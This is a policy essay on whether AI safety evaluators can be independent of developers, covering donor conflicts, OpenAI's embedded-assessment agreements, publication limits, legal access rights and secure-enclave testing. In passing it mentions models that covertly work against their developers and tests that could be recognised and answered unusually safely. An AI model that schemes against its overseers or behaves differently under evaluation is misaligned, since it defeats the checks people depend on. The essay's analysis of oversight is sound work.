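Political support can also fade. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that backing for the UK institute has weakened under the current government. Private donors are now paying to protect that backing. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's position on AI safety.

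The European Union's AI Office relies on donors for some of its evidence. It gained binding powers over the most capable models in August 2026, but it is short of staff who can test them. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both nonprofits, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. Both are doing this work to help the AI Office. When a regulator uses such tests, any doubts about the testers' other donors also apply to its evidence. Those donors include the developers behind the AI Safety Fund, which supports FAR.AI.

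### Pressure on publicly funded researchers

Public money often comes with limits on publication. In 2007 Bella Yazahmeidi and D'Arcy Holman published a survey of Australian public health academics about government interference. Of the 302 who replied, 21% reported at least one case, and governments most often interfered by altering, delaying or blocking publication. Fewer than half of the academics approached took part, and those with a grievance are more likely to respond, so the true rate may be lower.

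In Britain, the retired judge Stephen Sedley led an inquiry into delayed government research for the campaign group Sense about Science. He reported in 2016 that only four of 24 departments kept a central register of the research they had commissioned. Without one, the public may not know that a report exists, let alone that a minister is delaying it. A department that hires AI evaluators could avoid this by listing each study when it signs the contract and setting a publication date.

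Researchers can also favour their employer without being told to. *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), by Brian Fabo and colleagues, compared 54 studies by central bank economists and academics on quantitative easing, the policy in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. The central bank papers also reported larger effects and described them more favourably.

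Fabo and his colleagues also found that central bank economists who reported larger effects on output tended to get better promotions. A separate survey of central banks found that managers were often closely involved in research, for example in choosing topics and reviewing drafts.

This doesn't prove bias. Central bank economists may understand the policy better and have better data, and those who find large effects may be promoted for other good qualities. But central banks are public bodies with no shareholders, and many of their economists have secure jobs. They had far less to lose from an unwelcome finding than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, yet their results leaned towards their employer's policy. A government institute whose minister promotes AI investment could easily have the same problem.

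An institute can reduce conflicts of interest by separating the people who decide on publication and promotion from the people who run the policy. It can also pay an outside team to repeat some of its tests. Neither is common in AI evaluation.

### China

Chinese researchers have far fewer private funders. China has 539 billionaires, but ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money". Part of the reason is that since 2016 the Charity Law has required charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a separate law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years of the foreign nonprofit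 law they got about the same share from within China.

In 2023, companies gave 77% of the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received, compared with 7% of the $557 billion that American charities received. So a Chinese research group that turned down company money would be refusing most of the country's charitable money.

In China, the state pays for most safety work, often through bodies that also build AI. Shanghai AI Lab has a safety programme that produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also develops its own family of models, InternLM. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national working group on AI safety standards. The lab therefore competes with the developers whose models its safety researchers might assess, and has a say in the rules for all developers. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes,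 launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed by other organisations, with no budget or staff of its own.

Chinese state bodies still do valuable safety research. But a young Chinese researcher with an idea that officials don't yet care about has almost nobody to ask for money, whereas an American one can at least try Coefficient Giving and a handful of other funders.

### What donors and grantees could change

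Selling the shares would do most to answer the charge against Moskovitz and Tuna. Their nonprofit could sell its Anthropic stake and buy something unrelated to AI, so that its grant budget no longer depended on Anthropic's success. This was difficult while Anthropic was private, but the shares now trade on a public exchange, though early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. Even if the stake is worth $7.7 billion, that is less than a tenth of what Anthropic sold to the public in November, so a gradual sale should not move the price much. The nonprofit would miss any further growth, which has already given it billions of dollars to spend, and the donors would still have friends at the company.

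A blind trust would hand the shares to an independent manager so that the donors wouldn't know what they own. This works badly for a famous investment. Moskovitz knows that the shares went into the nonprofit, and he would assume they were still there unless the manager announced a sale. After a sale, the trust could keep the donors from learning about new holdings, but an exclusion rule would do that more simply.

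Recusal works when a conflict of interest affects only one person. Coefficient Giving could publish a rule that nobody who owns shares in a developer, or has a spouse or close friend there, takes part in grants to groups that evaluate it. METR could apply the same rule to staff assignments. But recusal can't help when the whole budget comes from the conflicted source. It is also hard for a small organisation in a close community, since Gyges's standard might leave METR with too few people to assess Anthropic.

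Donor caps should apply to sources of wealth as well as to individual donors, but they can be costly. The institute with a $10 million budget receives $6 million from three donors whose wealth is tied to the same developer. If it capped income from that source at 25%, the $4 million from its two unrelated donors would have to make up at least 75% of the total, so it could spend only $5.3 million, a cut of almost half. As with caps on an intermediary's donors, the institute would need several years to find new donors.

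Some donors' money came from outside AI. METR's supporters include the Packard Foundation, whose fortune came from Hewlett-Packard, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose money came from oil. Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders of AI safety. But now that Anthropic is a public company, index funds will probably buy its shares, so most large foundations will own a little of it. A rule against any donor with Anthropic shares would soon exclude nearly all large foundations. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as 5% of the donor's assets, and would have to cover indirect stakes, as an endowment's exclusion rule must.

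## Can researchers be independent when the developer controls access?

An evaluator whose donors own no AI shares still needs a developer's permission to examine a model before its release. Four agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 give a rough test of whether the source of an evaluator's money affects that permission, because the company made them at about the same time with groups that fund their staff in different ways.

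### Altman's pledge and the four agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Four agreements followed on 16 November, three with groups that already evaluated models and one with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

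| Assessor | Job | What the public will see | Who pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, after any redactions | Probably OpenAI |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Findings, after any redactions | METR's donors |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only | Transluce's donors |
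| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to help find and fix faults | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Probably OpenAI |

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR refuses payment for risk assessments, while Apollo normally charges for its work and is presumably charging OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

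The unpaid groups, Transluce and METR, did not get noticeably better access than Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code, data and training records, and can question intermediate versions of a model. But it may look only at agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and must ask OpenAI for anything more. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed.

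Four agreements for four different jobs can't establish a general rule. METR's work with two developers is a better comparison, because METR had the same donors and the same ban on company money in both cases. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access close to an employee's, while OpenAI gave them one training run, a difference that came from the developers.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research's assessors write their own conclusions, but OpenAI has a lot of control over the evidence they can show. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

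The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, if an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo evaluator that the company had skipped a safety test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits the report.

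The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer's remark may be wrong or out of date. But the evaluator's other option is to find proof, which is probably in records that OpenAI can withhold on security or intellectual-property grounds. An evaluator could therefore be fairly sure of a fact but unable to report it.

Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI never releases would stay out of the published report, even if thousands of employees used the model every day. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's executives. The committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, though Transluce describes it as independent.

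Transluce has also promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare what developers withheld, and a company would face some consequence for refusing.

### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

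OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, all of whom criticised the agreements. According to Mowshowitz, the company ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain after Altman's public commitment. The three may hold a grudge, but they knew unusually well what outsiders were asking for.

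OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House AI accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

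The critics are right about Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. By December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

It is harder to say whether the groups should have refused these terms. Limited work can still find real faults, and OpenAI could have offered no access at all. But a company can benefit from having respected evaluators' names on a programme that avoids the most awkward questions. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Refusal would work better if several groups agreed on the same minimum terms, as the September open letter proposed.

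### Free models and confidentiality agreements

Some of the in-kind support that developers give researchers is access to products anyone can buy. OpenAI has given product access to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and developers give METR free use of their models. A grant could pay for most of this instead. If METR paid the public price for released models, it would need a larger budget, but developers could no longer show displeasure by withdrawing free use.

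Other support cannot be bought. For its June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model. It also received a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, neither of which it could have bought from anyone. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

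METR refused OpenAI's money but still needed OpenAI's approval. METR's June terms on approval look weaker than the ones Apollo got in November, even though Apollo probably charges for its work.

Time inside a company is also limited. The two METR researchers and their colleague from Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had two days on site at first and six in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. METR's donors could have paid for sixty days on site, but the investigators would have needed OpenAI's permission to stay that long.

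Publicly funded researchers face the same limit. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to rely on the company's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Facebook and the 2020 election

Facebook has a longer record of giving outside researchers access. In 2020 the company agreed to let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. The company paid for the data collection, but the academics took no money from it and used foundation grants for assistants and teaching relief.

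The safeguards were strong. The academics published their plans before they saw the results and had the final say over the papers' text. The company could object only on grounds such as privacy or law. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, users had spent less time on the platform, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

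Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's appointed observer. He wrote in *Science*, alongside the papers, that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission".

Wagner's reasons mainly concerned the company's control over the research, rather than pay or control of the text. To protect users' privacy, the company's own staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses that the academics specified. The staff also knew what data existed and how the systems worked, while the academics often didn't know enough to ask for what they needed. The company and the academics decided together which studies to do first, but in Wagner's view the company framed those choices in ways that influenced which papers came out. The company could also decide whether to allow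 another such project.

A later dispute shows how much the setting of an experiment can matter. In 2024 a group led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Facebook had made dozens of emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, and that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter during that time. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and might have underestimated the effect of the normal one. The original researchers replied that they had warned results could differ at other times. Facebook was free to alter its product during the study, so this could happen without anyone breaking an agreement or changing the paper's wording.

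An earlier project, Social Science One, had even more independent funding. From 2018, a group of foundations, not Facebook, offered grants to researchers who would use Facebook's data. The company took so long to deliver the data that the foundations began to withdraw in 2019. Facebook released a large dataset in 2020, but the next year an Italian researcher noticed that some figures didn't match another Facebook report. The company had left out about half of its American users. The foundations could choose the researchers, but they couldn't make Facebook hand over complete data on time.

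### What money can buy

These cases suggest how far independent funding reaches at each of the six control points.

| Control point | What independent money can secure | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Any question that researchers can study from outside | Which internal questions fall within the agreed scope |
| Researcher | Who has a job and a salary | Who may work inside the company |
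| Method | Staff, time and computing power | Which models, records and employees researchers can use, and for how long |
| Publication | Freedom from a payer's veto | What confidentiality terms cover |
| Renewal | Salaries that continue after a harsh report | Whether to invite the researchers back |
| Access | Released products, on the terms open to any customer | Everything else |

Independent funding protects researchers most when their grants come up for renewal. It also does much to protect their choice of topic, their methods and their freedom to publish, provided they work entirely from outside the company. If they need something that only the developer has, the developer can set conditions on access that give it nearly all the power it would have had as their funder. The remedies below therefore try to replace the developer's permission or make it unnecessary.

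### A legal right of access

The European Union has the most developed right of this kind, in its Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator. The application has to show that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project and explain how the team will keep the data safe.
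2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether to approve the researcher and sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
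4. The regulator rules on the objection. A platform that breaks the Act can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.
5. The researcher must make the results public free of charge.

This takes the decision away from the firm, so a researcher who publishes a harsh study can apply again without needing the firm's goodwill. It also requires researchers to disclose their funding to get access, which a private agreement doesn't have to do. The EU has shown some willingness to enforce the broader rules. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted its public data.

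But a right to data about a running service doesn't include testing an unreleased model. The research topic must also concern risks to the EU, and the regulator has to be competent and quick. A for-profit evaluator such as Apollo would probably struggle to qualify as a research organisation.

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to do the work, and demand access that can include source code. But researchers can't apply to use this power, so the Commission chooses what to study. The Act also mainly covers models that companies have put on the market, and the models that worry evaluators most may never be released.

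A better law for AI would combine the two. Researchers would propose the questions, a regulator would approve them, and the developer would have to provide the models, records and interviews the work required. Every additional person with access to a model's internals could leak them, but the number of outsiders could be kept small. If a regulator approved ten projects a year, each the size of Apollo's pilot, a developer would host about 20 outsiders at a time. Vetting them would take real work, but a company with thousands of employees could manage it.

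### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help, but the developer's terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, which a safety test may involve. The developer can close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

A company that controls access can cut researchers off, as Facebook did in 2021. It disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. Facebook said that the researchers were collecting data in breach of its rules and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, required it to protect privacy. A senior official at the commission replied publicly that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

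In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts without some independent review. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the idea. The promise about accounts may matter more day to day, because most academics will never face a lawsuit but any of them can lose an account.

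American law gives this research only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harms. It reasoned that the obstacles they described came largely from companies' terms of service and account bans, which a copyright exemption would not change.

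A law protecting good-faith testing would cost little and would help small groups to which no developer would give internal access. But testers would see only what customers see, so they could not find dangerous flaws in internal models.

### Publicly owned computing

Researchers also need powerful computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has more than 5,000 advanced chips. With a machine like that, academics can run models that developers have published for download, retrain them and examine their inner workings. They don't need the developer's permission, and no company can see what they are testing.

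Public computing programmes can also depend on AI companies. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation began as a pilot in 2024, relied heavily on company donations. Nvidia offered $30 million in support, Microsoft offered $20 million, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and related subjects. Researchers applied to a public body for access, but some of the tools came from companies they might want to study.

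Publicly owned computers let researchers study downloadable models without depending on the developer. They don't help with closed models, because the developer won't give a university a copy to run. Public computing is therefore most useful for questions that any capable model can help answer, such as whether a method for detecting deception works at all.

### Keeping the evaluator's questions secret

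A developer that hosts a test can usually see the evaluator's questions. It could train later models on them or, in principle, recognise them and give unusually safe answers. FrontierMath raised a similar worry because OpenAI could see most of the solutions.

MINT Lab describes a technique that lets a developer keep its model secret and an evaluator keep its questions secret. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that rents out the machine, so the company can't read the customer's data or swap in different code. An evaluation needs the same protection between two users, the developer and the evaluator, who don't trust each other.

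The solution is based on a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both sides agree in advance on published code that takes their secrets as inputs and releases only the agreed result. The enclave then proves that it ran that code. For AI, the developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and both would see the score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in one trial, with a secret set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

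This would stop a developer from preparing for the exact questions. It could also help settle doubts like the one about which version of o3 OpenAI had tested. If the enclave recorded a digital fingerprint of the model, an inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the version customers use. But the method suits fixed tests with agreed scores. Researchers can't use it to read years of training records or ask an engineer why someone ignored a warning, and the developer still has to agree to load the model.

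### Employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators need some information that only employees know, and interviewing people from an approved list is a poor way to get it. An employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders may say little even in an approved interview.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators. Extending it to cover reports to accredited evaluators would let employees speak to them without first asking their employer, while the evaluators' duty of confidentiality protected trade secrets. The developer could no longer veto these conversations, but it could still object to publication of a genuine secret.

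Courts can also force companies to produce records that no evaluator could get by asking. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But lawsuits normally start after the harm, and companies often persuade judges to seal sensitive documents. Researchers may therefore wait years for evidence that an embedded evaluator could have seen at the time.
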